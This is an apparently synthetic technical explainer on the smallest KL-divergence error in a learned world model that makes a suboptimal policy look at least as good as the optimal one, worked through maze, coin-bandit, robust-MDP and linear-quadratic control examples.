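# How much error in a learned world model makes a suboptimal policy look as good as the optimal one

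## World models, policy values and KL divergence

A world model is a simulator learned from recorded experience of an environment. Given the current state and an action, it predicts the next state. With a good world model, a robotics team can test a controller without moving a robot. But no learned simulator is perfect, and a small error for some states and actions can do more harm than a large error for others.

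A robot in a maze might have two routes to the goal. The better route goes around an obstacle and takes 15 steps. The worse one runs into a wall, turns back and goes the long way round, which takes 25. If the learned simulator has a single fault that lets the robot pass through the wall at that spot, the worse route takes 9 steps in simulation, and anyone who compares the two routes there will pick the wrong one. Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, produced this kind of fault by searching for a small change to a learned maze model that would make a bad route look best.

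To calculate how wrong a world model must be before a suboptimal choice looks at least as good as the optimal one, we need an exact definition of "good" and an exact measure of "wrong". We define "good" using reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act for reward, and measure "wrong" using information theory.

### Policies and their values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance that this action leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the maze, a state might consist of the robot's position and whether it has just hit a wall, and an action is a direction to move in.

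The transition probabilities $P$ are the true dynamics. A world model puts its own estimate $\widehat P$ in their place. Some world models learn the reward too, but the analysis is simpler with a known reward, since all the error then sits in $\widehat P$. (The term also has a looser use. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that people apply it to networks that encode predictive regularities without exposing any separate dynamics function. Nobody can run a policy step by step inside a network like that, so only the explicit kind matters here.)

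A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected total reward it earns. If every run lasts exactly $T$ steps, the value is

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

and if runs have no fixed end, the usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards:

$$V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

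*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, explains that the discount $\gamma$ can be interpreted as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step. The run then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

If the robot earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it, with $\gamma=0.99$, the 15-step route is worth $0.99^{15}$, or 0.860, and the 25-step route is worth 0.778. The value gap, which is the optimal policy's value minus the suboptimal policy's value, is 0.082. In the faulty simulator, the 25-step route takes only 9 steps and is worth 0.914, so the gap is −0.054. The value gap therefore depends on the model used to compute it. A ranking reversal occurs when policy A has a higher value than policy B in one model, but B's value is at least as high as A's in another.

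A policy's value also has a second form, which turns out to be the more useful one for tracking errors. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair. For the discounted case, Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, define it as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the whole thing sum to one. For runs of fixed length, the expected number of visits to each pair does the same job. The value is then just the average reward under the occupancy, scaled up by the effective horizon:

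$$V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The dynamics enter this formula only through $d^{\pi}$. So if a simulator has the right rewards, its value for a policy can be wrong only if the simulated policy reaches the wrong states, or the right states at the wrong times. The gap in the wall causes this error for the bad route but not for the good one.

### What people train world models on, and what they use them for

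The training data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The textbook method is maximum likelihood, which picks the $\widehat P$ that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probability. This is equivalent to minimising the log loss, the average of $-\log \widehat P(s'\mid s,a)$ over the data. With natural logarithms, the log loss is measured in nats.

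Jiang (2024) observes in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that very little deep reinforcement learning fits a probabilistic model this way. More commonly, the model predicts a single next state and is penalised for its distance from the real one. This is equivalent to maximum likelihood under special assumptions, such as Gaussian noise of a known size, but in general a small distance error does not make the predicted distribution close to the true one. Jiang points to models trained on raw pixels that generate configurations the real system can never produce. A robot embedded in a wall would be an example.

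A trained world model has two main uses. The first is to evaluate existing policies. Reinforcement learning has no ready equivalent of the held-out test set in ordinary machine learning, so, as Ariq and Ahmad point out, choosing between saved versions of a policy normally requires new trials in the environment. Running each candidate in a frozen world model takes far fewer resources. *RoboWorld* (2026) evaluated eight robot policies from a real-world benchmark this way. At each step, the policy chose an action based on the world model's latest generated observation, and the world model generated the next observation from that action. The full evaluation took 100 GPU-hours.

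The second use is planning, in which an algorithm searches the model for actions that reach a goal. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) uses a learned transition function where a robot planner would normally have a physics engine. A conventional planner can check a proposed path for collisions, but this one can't, because the model represents obstacles only implicitly, by not predicting motions through them. If the model wrongly predicts such a motion, the planner can't detect the error, and a plan that reaches the goal in the model may not reach it in the world. The same model often serves both purposes. For example, *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) uses one simulator to evaluate robot policies, improve them and plan at run time.

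In either use, the model is trained to predict accurately, but the user cares about reward, which does not appear in the training loss. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) made this mismatch explicit. A lower log loss does not necessarily give a better controller. Whether it at least limits how bad the controller can be depends on how prediction error relates to value, and working that out requires a measure of distance between distributions.

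### KL divergence and total variation

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the expected log-likelihood ratio of $P$ to $Q$ when the outcomes come from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $P$ can produce an outcome to which $Q$ gives probability zero.

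Total variation distance is a coarser measure than KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

Take a fair coin as the truth and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{model})=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.4}=-0.0912+0.1116=0.0204 \text{ nats}.$$

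The total variation distance is 0.1. Reversing the roles, so that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model assigns heads a probability of 50%, gives a KL divergence of 0.0201 nats. The two directions nearly agree here, but they can differ greatly. The divergence is infinite if the coin is fair and the model assigns heads a probability of 100%, but 0.693 nats if the coin always lands heads and the model assigns heads a probability of 50%.

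*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses the closed form $-\tfrac12\log(1-4\varepsilon^2)$ for the KL divergence between a fair coin and a model whose probability of heads is off by $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this is about $2\varepsilon^2$, so halving the model's error cuts the divergence to roughly a quarter. A tiny KL divergence can therefore still go with a noticeable difference in probabilities.

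Pinsker's inequality says how noticeable:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

For the coin, the bound is 0.101, very close to the true distance of 0.1. However, a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small divergence. If an accident happens once in a thousand runs and the model gives it zero probability, the distance may be as little as 0.001 while the divergence of the truth from the model is infinite.

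If the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and 1, its expected value under two distributions differs by at most the total variation distance between them. Jiang uses this bound to set out the standard argument for trusting a model fitted by maximum likelihood. With enough data and a class of models that contains the true dynamics, the KL divergence becomes small. The total variation distance is then also small, by Pinsker's inequality, and so is the error in a policy's value, provided that the data cover the places the policy goes.

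### From single steps to whole runs

A policy earns its reward over a whole run, while a world model predicts one step at a time. The chain rule connects the two. Under the true dynamics, a trajectory $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_T)$ has probability

$$p^{\pi}(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Run the same policy in the world model, and its probability $\widehat p^{\pi}(\tau)$ has the same form with $\widehat P$ in place of $P$. The starting distribution and the policy appear in both products, so they cancel in the ratio. Only the transitions remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. Averaging over runs in the true environment gives

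$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{\pi}\,\|\,\widehat p^{\pi})=\sum_{s,a}N^{\pi}(s,a)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\widehat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $N^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ under the true dynamics. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers many episodes in a row and an agent that changes its policy as it learns.

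Each error therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy meets it. A policy that meets a transition like the coin above 50 times in a run accumulates 50 × 0.0204, or about 1.02 nats. A pair that the policy never visits adds nothing, whatever the model predicts there. The good route through the maze never touches the faulty wall, so its trajectories have the same distribution in the simulator as in reality, and driving along it would never expose the fault.

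### What the training loss reveals

Could one simply read the KL divergence off the training loss? Almost. Adding and subtracting $\log P$ inside the log loss splits it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\widehat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(s'\mid s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\widehat P(s'\mid s,a)}\right].$$

All three averages run over the state-action pairs in the data, with next states drawn from the true dynamics. The first term on the right is the entropy of the environment, its own randomness, and no model can have a lower average loss. The second is KL(true‖learned), averaged over the data. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) gives the same split for forecasting in general, and *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves it for world models that predict states, rewards and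 observations together. A model's excess log loss, its loss minus the lowest possible loss, therefore equals the KL divergence on the data distribution. For the fair coin, the model that predicts 0.6 has a loss of 0.7136 nats, the lowest possible loss is 0.6931, and the difference is the 0.0204 found earlier.

We can't work out a model's error from its loss without knowing the floor. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.5 on every toss has a loss of 0.6931 nats whatever the coin does. The model is perfect if the coin is fair, but if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the floor is 0.3251 nats and the model is off by 0.368 nats, eighteen times the error in the earlier example. With a single coin, we could count heads and work out the floor. In a large environment, the same state and action may never come up twice, so there would be no frequencies to count.

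Real floors can be sizeable. *ECHO* (2026), which trains language-model agents to predict the output of a computer terminal as they work in it, found that the loss on that output levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token. The paper attributes this to file names, byte counts and error formats that vary unpredictably. That may be right, but a plateau gives only an upper limit on the floor. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which estimates the noise floor during training to subtract it, notes that for a model of finite capacity the estimate also includes any error the model cannot remove. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) instead extrapolates, treating the level that the loss approaches as models grow as the entropy of the data, and any loss above that level as KL divergence. This assumes that the fit would become exact with unlimited data, model size and computation.

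Comparing models by their loss is safer because the floor does not depend on the model. As Xiong and colleagues point out, a drop in loss on a fixed validation set therefore equals the drop in KL divergence. We can know that a model has improved by 0.01 nats without knowing how much KL divergence remains. But this comparison fails when the models predict different things. Many world models compress observations into an internal code and then predict the next code, and Jiang shows that each choice of code has its own floor. A high loss might mean a bad model, or a good one whose code keeps more of the environment's randomness.

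Even if the floor were known, a small excess log loss wouldn't guarantee that the simulator ranks the maze robot's routes correctly, because the excess is an average over the data, while a run's divergence depends on where the policy goes. Suppose the simulator gives the robot a 90% chance of passing through the wall, when in truth it always stops. The divergence of the truth from the model at that spot is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, which is a large error. The bad route now looks worth 0.90, against 0.86 for the good one. But if only one recorded transition in 10,000 has the robot pushing against that piece of wall, the error adds just 0.00023 nats to the average loss.

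## The question as a constrained minimisation

An error that adds only 0.00023 nats to the average log loss can reverse the ranking of two routes through a maze if it occurs at the right piece of wall. The simulator could have much larger errors elsewhere in the maze and still rank the routes correctly. Because the tolerable error depends on its location, getting a single number requires assuming the worst placement. The suboptimality cost, $K$, is the size of the smallest total change to a model's transition probabilities that makes the suboptimal policy look at least as good as the optimal one.

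### The definition

Call the starting point the reference model, $P_0$. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy in it and $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ a policy with a lower value, and write $V^{\pi}(P)$ for the value of a policy in an alternative model $P$. Then

$$K=\inf_{P}\Big\{\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\;:\;V^{\pi_{\text{sub}}}(P)\ge V^{\pi^*}(P)\Big\}.$$

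The weight $w(s,a)$ sets how much an error at state $s$ and action $a$ counts. The infimum is the minimum distance if a closest model exists, and otherwise the limit that the distances of ever closer models approach. A confusing model is an alternative model that meets the condition and lies close to the reference.

Radji and Maillard, who use the term "confusing instance", weight each state-action pair by the number of visits the optimal policy makes to it in $T$ steps of the reference model. By the chain rule, the sum is then the divergence between whole runs of the optimal policy in the two models. If $K$ is small, the models are hard to tell apart by watching only the optimal policy, even though the policies rank differently in them. The choice of weights matters a great deal when there are many steps. *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows any weights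 that sum to one, and adds a second KL term for errors in the reward.

Radji and Maillard's definition sums the divergence over the steps, but their search procedure divides the sum by $T$, so it outputs the divergence per step. They also take the infimum over the parameters of a neural network rather than over all possible dynamics. The resulting $K$ is at least as large as the $K$ for unrestricted dynamics, and it may be much larger because a network can rarely change one transition without changing others.

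Their definition also requires the suboptimal policy to be strictly better, though the procedure accepts a tie. This rarely changes the infimum. If the policies tie in a model, a small further change to the transitions normally puts the suboptimal policy ahead, and the resulting increase in the objective goes to zero with the size of the change. *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Finite Support Models* (Honda and Takemura, 2009) proves that the infimum is the same for one-step problems with bounded rewards, by showing that the minimum changes continuously with the mean reward the worse option has to reach. Allowing ties is more convenient because a closest model then exists, as *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (2022) shows for the same kind of problem.

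The exceptions involve model classes with a hard boundary. Suppose two routes are identical except that one crosses a rough patch, and no model in the class allows negative friction there. A model with zero friction makes the routes tie, and its error is finite if the robot's movements are noisy enough. But no model in the class makes the rough route strictly better, so the strict version of $K$ is infinite.

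### True dynamics or learned model as the reference

Nothing in the definition says which model should be the reference, and the two obvious choices answer different questions.

With the true dynamics as the reference, $K$ is the smallest error at which a learned model can make the suboptimal policy look as good as the optimal one. Any learned model with a smaller divergence ranks the two policies correctly. If each state-action pair is weighted by its share of the training data, the weighted sum is the model's excess log loss, so a model whose excess log loss is below $K$ ranks them correctly. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) also takes the true environment as the reference, and uses an optimisation over alternative environments to determine how much reward any learner must give up while learning the true one. This choice of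 reference suits a theorem about what learners can achieve, but it is less useful to someone who has a learned model, because computing $K$ requires the true dynamics, and anyone who had those could compare the policies directly.

With the learned model as the reference, $\pi^*$ is the policy that is optimal in that model, and $K$ measures how close the model is to the nearest world in which its ranking of the two policies is wrong. Radji and Maillard use this version. It needs only the learned model, the rewards and the two policies, so it is the only version that can be computed without knowing the true model.

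The two can give quite different numbers. Suppose that only the one piece of wall in the maze is in doubt, and count an error there once, since the bad route meets the wall once per run. If the robot passes through with probability $p$, the bad route is worth $0.914p+0.778(1-p)$, which equals the good route's 0.860 at $p=0.606$. The true $p$ is zero. The bad route therefore looks at least as good as the good one only in a learned model with $p$ of 0.606 or higher, and the divergence of the truth from the nearest such model is $-\log(1-0.606)$, or 0.93 nats. For the faulty simulator, with $p=0.9$, the divergence was 2.3 nats.

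Now take that simulator as the reference. The bad route is optimal in it, and the nearest world where that route is no longer optimal has $p=0.606$. The divergence of a 0.9 chance from a 0.606 chance is only 0.22 nats.

Radji and Maillard interpret a high $K$ as a sign that the model is reliable for decisions, and a low $K$ as a sign that it needs more data. The maze is a reason for caution about the first interpretation, because a simulator with $p=0.999$ is further from the truth than one with $p=0.9$, yet its $K$ is 0.49 nats instead of 0.22. The more probability a model puts on its mistake, the further it is from the worlds that contradict it, which raises $K$. A high $K$ is therefore reassuring only if there is separate reason to think that the true dynamics lie within $K$ of the learned model. The log loss doesn't directly provide such a reason, because it measures the divergence in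 the other direction.

There is still a precedent for plugging estimates into the formula. Honda and Takemura study a gambler who chooses among slot machines. Their algorithm computes $K$ from the rewards seen so far instead of the true reward distributions, and they prove that it does as well in the long run as any consistent method can. But the gambler keeps playing every machine occasionally, which eventually corrects mistaken estimates, while a frozen world model has no way to correct its errors.

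### One decision between two options

The minimisation has an exact solution in a bandit problem, where each policy makes a single choice and then collects its reward. Suppose the better option succeeds with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.5, and each success earns a reward of 1. An alternative model is then a different pair of probabilities. Let $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ be the KL divergence of a success probability $x$ from a success probability $y$.

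Suppose first that each option has a weight of 1. If the model is wrong only about the worse option, it has to raise 0.5 to 0.6, a divergence of $\mathrm{kl}(0.5,0.6)=0.0204$ nats, the figure found earlier for the fair coin. If it is wrong only about the better option, it has to lower 0.6 to 0.5, a divergence of $\mathrm{kl}(0.6,0.5)=0.0201$ nats. The total divergence is smallest when the model is slightly wrong about both. If the two probabilities meet at 0.55, the divergences are 0.0050 and 0.0051 nats, about 0.0101 in total. This is about half the divergence of a single full-sized error, because halving an error cuts its divergence to about a quarter and there are two errors.

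With unequal weights $w_1$ on the better option and $w_2$ on the worse one, the two means still meet, but closer to the one with more weight. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, prove that the cheapest meeting point is the weighted average of the original means, $m=(w_1\mu_1+w_2\mu_2)/(w_1+w_2)$, for a family of distributions that includes coins and Gaussians with known variance. For Gaussian rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence between means $x$ and $y$ is $(x-y)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The better option moves by a fraction $w_2/(w_1+w_2)$ of the gap $\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_2$ and the worse one by $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$, and adding the two costs gives

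$$K=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{w_1w_2}{w_1+w_2}.$$

For the coins, whose variance is close to 0.25, this formula gives 0.0100 nats when $\Delta=0.1$ and both weights equal 1, and the exact value is 0.0101. Halving the value gap cuts $K$ to a quarter, so a model has to be much more accurate to separate two good policies than to separate a good one from a poor one.

The weights matter as much as the gap. Suppose nine-tenths of the training data come from the better option, as could easily happen if a good policy collected them. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the coins' modelled probabilities meet at 0.59, and the excess log loss is 0.0018 nats. With an even split, it would be 0.0051 nats. The lopsided data set therefore lets a model get the ranking wrong with about a third of the excess log loss, and nearly all of the error is in the option with little data.

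When $w_1$ is very large, only the worse option's mean changes. Bandit theory usually works with this case. *The Confusing Instance Principle for Online Linear Quadratic Control* (Radji and Maillard, 2025) gives the standard form, which keeps the better option's mean fixed and finds the smallest divergence that lifts the worse option above it. The assumption is reasonable for a competent learner, which chooses the best option most of the time and so has little uncertainty about its mean. If $w_2$ is zero, $K$ is zero too, because errors in the worse option carry no weight. Counting only the optimal policy's visits gives zero weight to any option that policy never picks.

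### Rewards between success and failure

A reward often takes many values, and then the worse option's mean doesn't determine how easy it is to misjudge. Suppose the reward $X$ lies between 0 and 1 with distribution $F$, and the model must give it a mean of at least $\mu$. The minimisation now runs over every distribution on the interval, which is an infinite-dimensional set. Honda and Takemura reduced it to a search for one number. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011), their formula is

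$$\min_{G:\;\mathbb{E}_G[X]\ge\mu}\mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,G)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1/(1-\mu)}\mathbb{E}_F\big[\log\big(1-\lambda(X-\mu)\big)\big].$$

Half of the proof is short, and *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) gives a version of it. If a function $g$ is never negative and its average under $G$ is at most 1, then the average of $\log g$ under $F$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(F\|G)$. The function $1-\lambda(x-\mu)$ qualifies because the limit on $\lambda$ keeps it from going negative, and its average is at most 1 under every $G$ with a mean of at least $\mu$. So each allowed value of $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(F\|G)$ among such $G$. The harder half is to show that the best $\lambda$ gives a bound equal to that minimum. Honda and Takemura prove this for distributions with finitely many values, using Lagrange multipliers. Shekhar and Agrawal (2026), in *Dual Representation of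 Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints*, extend the result to arbitrary distributions, vectors of rewards and divergences other than KL. They do this by rounding each reward at random to a nearby grid point in a way that preserves the mean.

For the coin with a success probability of 0.5 and a target of 0.6, the best $\lambda$ is 0.417 and the formula gives 0.0204 nats, as before. An option whose reward is always exactly 0.5 has the same mean, but the maximum is at the edge of the allowed range, $\lambda=2.5$, and the formula gives $\log 1.25$, or 0.223 nats, about eleven times as much. The nearest confusing model gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.8 and a reward of 1, which the real option never gives, with probability 0.2.

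These two options are the extremes. The logarithm in the formula is concave, so for a fixed mean its average is lowest when the rewards are as spread out as possible and highest when they don't vary. So if an option has a mean of 0.5, rewards between 0 and 1 and a value gap of 0.1, the smallest model error that makes it look as good as the best option is between 0.0204 and 0.223 nats, depending on how its rewards are spread.

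Without the upper limit on rewards, $K$ would be zero for every gap, because a model could add an enormous reward with a tiny probability and raise the mean as far as needed while barely increasing the KL divergence.

For lowering the better option's mean, *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (2025) gives the mirror-image formula, which averages $\log(1+\lambda(X-\mu))$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/\mu$. If the model can be wrong about both options, the calculation adds their weighted errors and finds the common mean that minimises the sum.

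The same formula applies to a single doubtful transition in a longer problem, with the value of the next state replacing the reward. In the real maze, the wall always stops the robot, so the bad route is always worth 0.778 and is the option that never varies. The highest possible value is 0.914 and the target is 0.860, so the formula gives $\log\frac{0.914-0.778}{0.914-0.860}$, which matches the 0.93 nats found above, up to rounding.

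### Fixing the error and finding the worst gap

The problem can also run the other way. Instead of fixing the outcome and minimising the error, fix a KL budget $\kappa$ and find the lowest value gap in any model within it:

$$g(\kappa)=\min_{P}\Big\{V^{\pi^*}(P)-V^{\pi_{\text{sub}}}(P)\;:\;\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\kappa\Big\}.$$

With no budget, $g$ is the value gap in the reference model. A larger budget allows more models, so $g$ can only fall, and $K$ is the budget at which it reaches zero. For the two coins, with errors only in the worse option, it falls like this:

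| KL budget (nats) | Highest success probability for the worse option | Worst value gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 0.522 | 0.078 |
| 0.005 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 0.010 | 0.570 | 0.030 |
| 0.0204 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.040 | 0.639 | −0.039 |

The first 0.001 nats of error, a twentieth of $K$, remove more than a fifth of the gap. This version is often more informative than $K$ alone because it also shows how small the gap could become when the ranking stays the same. If the ranking changes, the table shows how much the model could overrate the worse option.

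A rival family of bandit algorithms needs the highest mean within a given divergence, while Honda and Takemura's needs the smallest divergence for a given mean. They found the second problem easier to compute. The formula above turns it into a search over $\lambda$ between simple limits, whereas the first problem has the logarithms in its constraint. The best $\lambda$ also connects the two problems, because it is the rate at which the smallest divergence rises with the target mean. For the coins that rate is 0.417 nats per unit of mean, so closing the last 0.01 of the gap adds about 0.004 nats.

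The multi-step version of the fixed-budget problem comes from the theory of robust Markov decision processes. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, were concerned that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can badly degrade the policy that looks best. They replaced each estimated distribution with a set of distributions around it and scored each policy by its lowest value over those sets. One can compute this worst case by working backwards from the final step, finding at each state and action the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected value for what follows.

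With a KL budget $t$ around an estimate $q$, Iyengar shows that the lowest mean of a quantity $v$ is

$$\min_{p:\;\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le t}\mathbb{E}_p[v]=-\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{t\gamma+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-v/\gamma}\big]\Big\},$$

again a search over one number. Here the alternative distribution comes first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in $K$. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of their work, treat both orders. They derive the one that matches $K$ from the likelihood of the data, and it too comes down to a search over one number. The whole calculation takes little longer than ordinary planning.

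This efficiency depends on a condition that Iyengar calls rectangularity, which requires that the choice of distribution at one state and action not restrict the choice at any other. Unlike separate budgets, the single budget in $g(\kappa)$ violates this condition, because error in one place reduces the error allowed elsewhere. The larger difference is that a robust Markov decision process involves the value of one policy, while a ranking compares the values of two.

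### What changes with more than one step

For fixed weights, the total divergence remains convex in the alternative model for any number of steps, so a local search would find the minimum if the suboptimal policy did not also have to be at least as good as the optimal one. With only two steps, this condition can already make the set of confusing models non-convex, because the average of two confusing models may not be confusing.

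Suppose both policies start with the same action, which takes the robot to room A or room B with equal probability. The good policy then succeeds with probability 0.8 in room A and 0.4 in room B, and the bad one with probability 0.7 and 0.3. Overall, the policies are worth 0.6 and 0.5, as with the coins. Consider two confusing models, both of which rank the bad policy higher. In the first, the robot reaches room A 90% of the time and the good policy's chance of success there falls to 0.68, so the good policy is worth 0.652 and the bad one 0.660. In the second, the robot reaches room B 90% of the time and the good policy's chance there falls to 0.28, so the policies are worth 0.332 and 0.340. Averaging the two models' transition probabilities makes the rooms equally likely again and gives the good policy chances of 0.74 in room A and 0.34 in room B. The policies are then worth 0.54 and 0.50,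 so the averaged model ranks them correctly even though both original models rank them wrongly.

This happens because calculating a policy's value involves multiplying probabilities from successive steps, and the same altered first step applies to both policies. The best direction for one error therefore depends on the other errors. For example, sending the robot to room A more often helps the bad policy overtake the good one only if the model also underrates the good policy in room A.

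Comparing the lowest value the good policy could have with the highest value the bad one could have, each found with the efficient method above, can suggest a reversal that no single model produces, because the two values may come from different models. Suppose that only the first step is in doubt and the chance of reaching room A might be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The good policy is worth at least 0.52 and the bad one at most 0.58. These bounds overlap, but the first requires a 30% chance of room A and the second a 70% chance. In any single model, the good policy is ahead by exactly 0.1. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, raise this objection to the usual test of whether a new policy can safely replace an existing one. They point out that if the model's errors are large enough, the existing policy may fail the test even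 against itself.

Their alternative is to evaluate both policies in the same altered model and look for the smallest difference between their values. This is the fixed-budget problem for two given policies, except that each state and action has its own budget and the distance is L1, which is twice the total variation distance. Working backwards no longer solves the problem in general, because the worst distribution at one state can depend on the rest of the model. Suppose the two policies take different routes that later cross the same bridge. A higher chance of getting across favours whichever policy is more likely to reach the bridge, and that depends on earlier transitions, which may also be wrong. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even with separate budgets. It becomes tractable if the existing policy's transitions are known exactly, because that policy's value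 is then fixed and only the new policy's worst case has to be found. They argue that this is often a fair approximation, since the data usually come from running the existing policy.

Stability can make the minimisation difficult, as shared transitions can. In linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, Radji and Maillard find that the divergence is strictly convex but the constraint is not. They attribute this to stability, because a controller that stabilises one system can destabilise a slightly different one, making the cost infinite, and the average of two stable systems may itself be unstable. They therefore search only along a line between the reference and a second system in which the other controller is known to be better. Any confusing model found this way gives an upper bound on $K$, but a closer one may lie off the line.

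## Which transitions count, and in which direction KL is taken

The definition of $K$ leaves open the weights $w(s,a)$ and which of the two models comes first in the divergence. Weighting by the optimal policy's visits, as Radji and Maillard do, suits an agent that learns as it acts, but it makes much less sense for someone ranking two policies in a frozen simulator. With these weights, a model can reverse the ranking even when its weighted divergence is exactly zero, as long as it is wrong only about state-action pairs the optimal policy never visits.

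### A reversal that costs nothing

The good route through the maze never touches the faulty wall, so there the problem is obvious. But it also arises when both policies pass through the same states. Take a cart whose distance from its target is $x$, and a controller that applies a push $u$:

$$x'=ax+bu+\text{noise}.$$

Let $a=b=1$, let the noise be Gaussian with variance 1, and let each step cost $x^2+u^2$. The controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, so $u=-kx$, and the cart then follows $x'=(a-bk)x+\text{noise}$. Engineers call $a-bk$ the closed loop. In the long run the variance of $x$ is $1/(1-(a-bk)^2)$, which gives an average cost per step of

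$$J(k)=\frac{1+k^2}{1-(a-bk)^2}.$$

The best controller has $k=0.618$ and costs 1.618 per step. A gentler one with $k=0.5$ costs 1.667.

Suppose a learned model has $a=0.8764$ and $b=0.8$. For $k=0.618$, the closed loop is 0.382 in both the true and learned models, so the runs have the same distribution and the KL divergence along them is zero. No amount of data from that controller could distinguish the two models. For $k=0.5$, however, the closed loop falls from 0.5 to 0.476 in the learned model and the cost falls to 1.617, which makes this gentler controller look better than $k=0.618$.

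Counting the suboptimal policy's visits instead does detect the error. Radji and Maillard show that, for linear control with unit noise, the divergence per step is half the squared difference between the closed loops, times the variance of the state in the reference model. For $k=0.5$ this is 0.00037 nats. But these weights miss errors that change only the optimal policy's closed loop. With $a=0.865$ and $b=0.73$, the closed loop for $k=0.5$ stays at exactly 0.5, so the divergence is zero, yet the cost of $k=0.618$ rises to 1.668 and the ranking reverses again. $K$ is positive only if both policies' visits count. If they count equally, the smallest divergence that reverses the ranking is about 0.0002 nats per step, and it comes from shifting both closed loops a little, as with the two coins.

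Some errors of this kind are harmless. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, call a change to the model invisible if it leaves the data collected under the optimal controller unchanged. If pushing isn't penalized, the best controller for the cart is $k=a/b$, which cancels the current distance completely. Small invisible changes then scale $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, so the best controller stays the same. If pushing is penalized, invisible changes can change the best controller.

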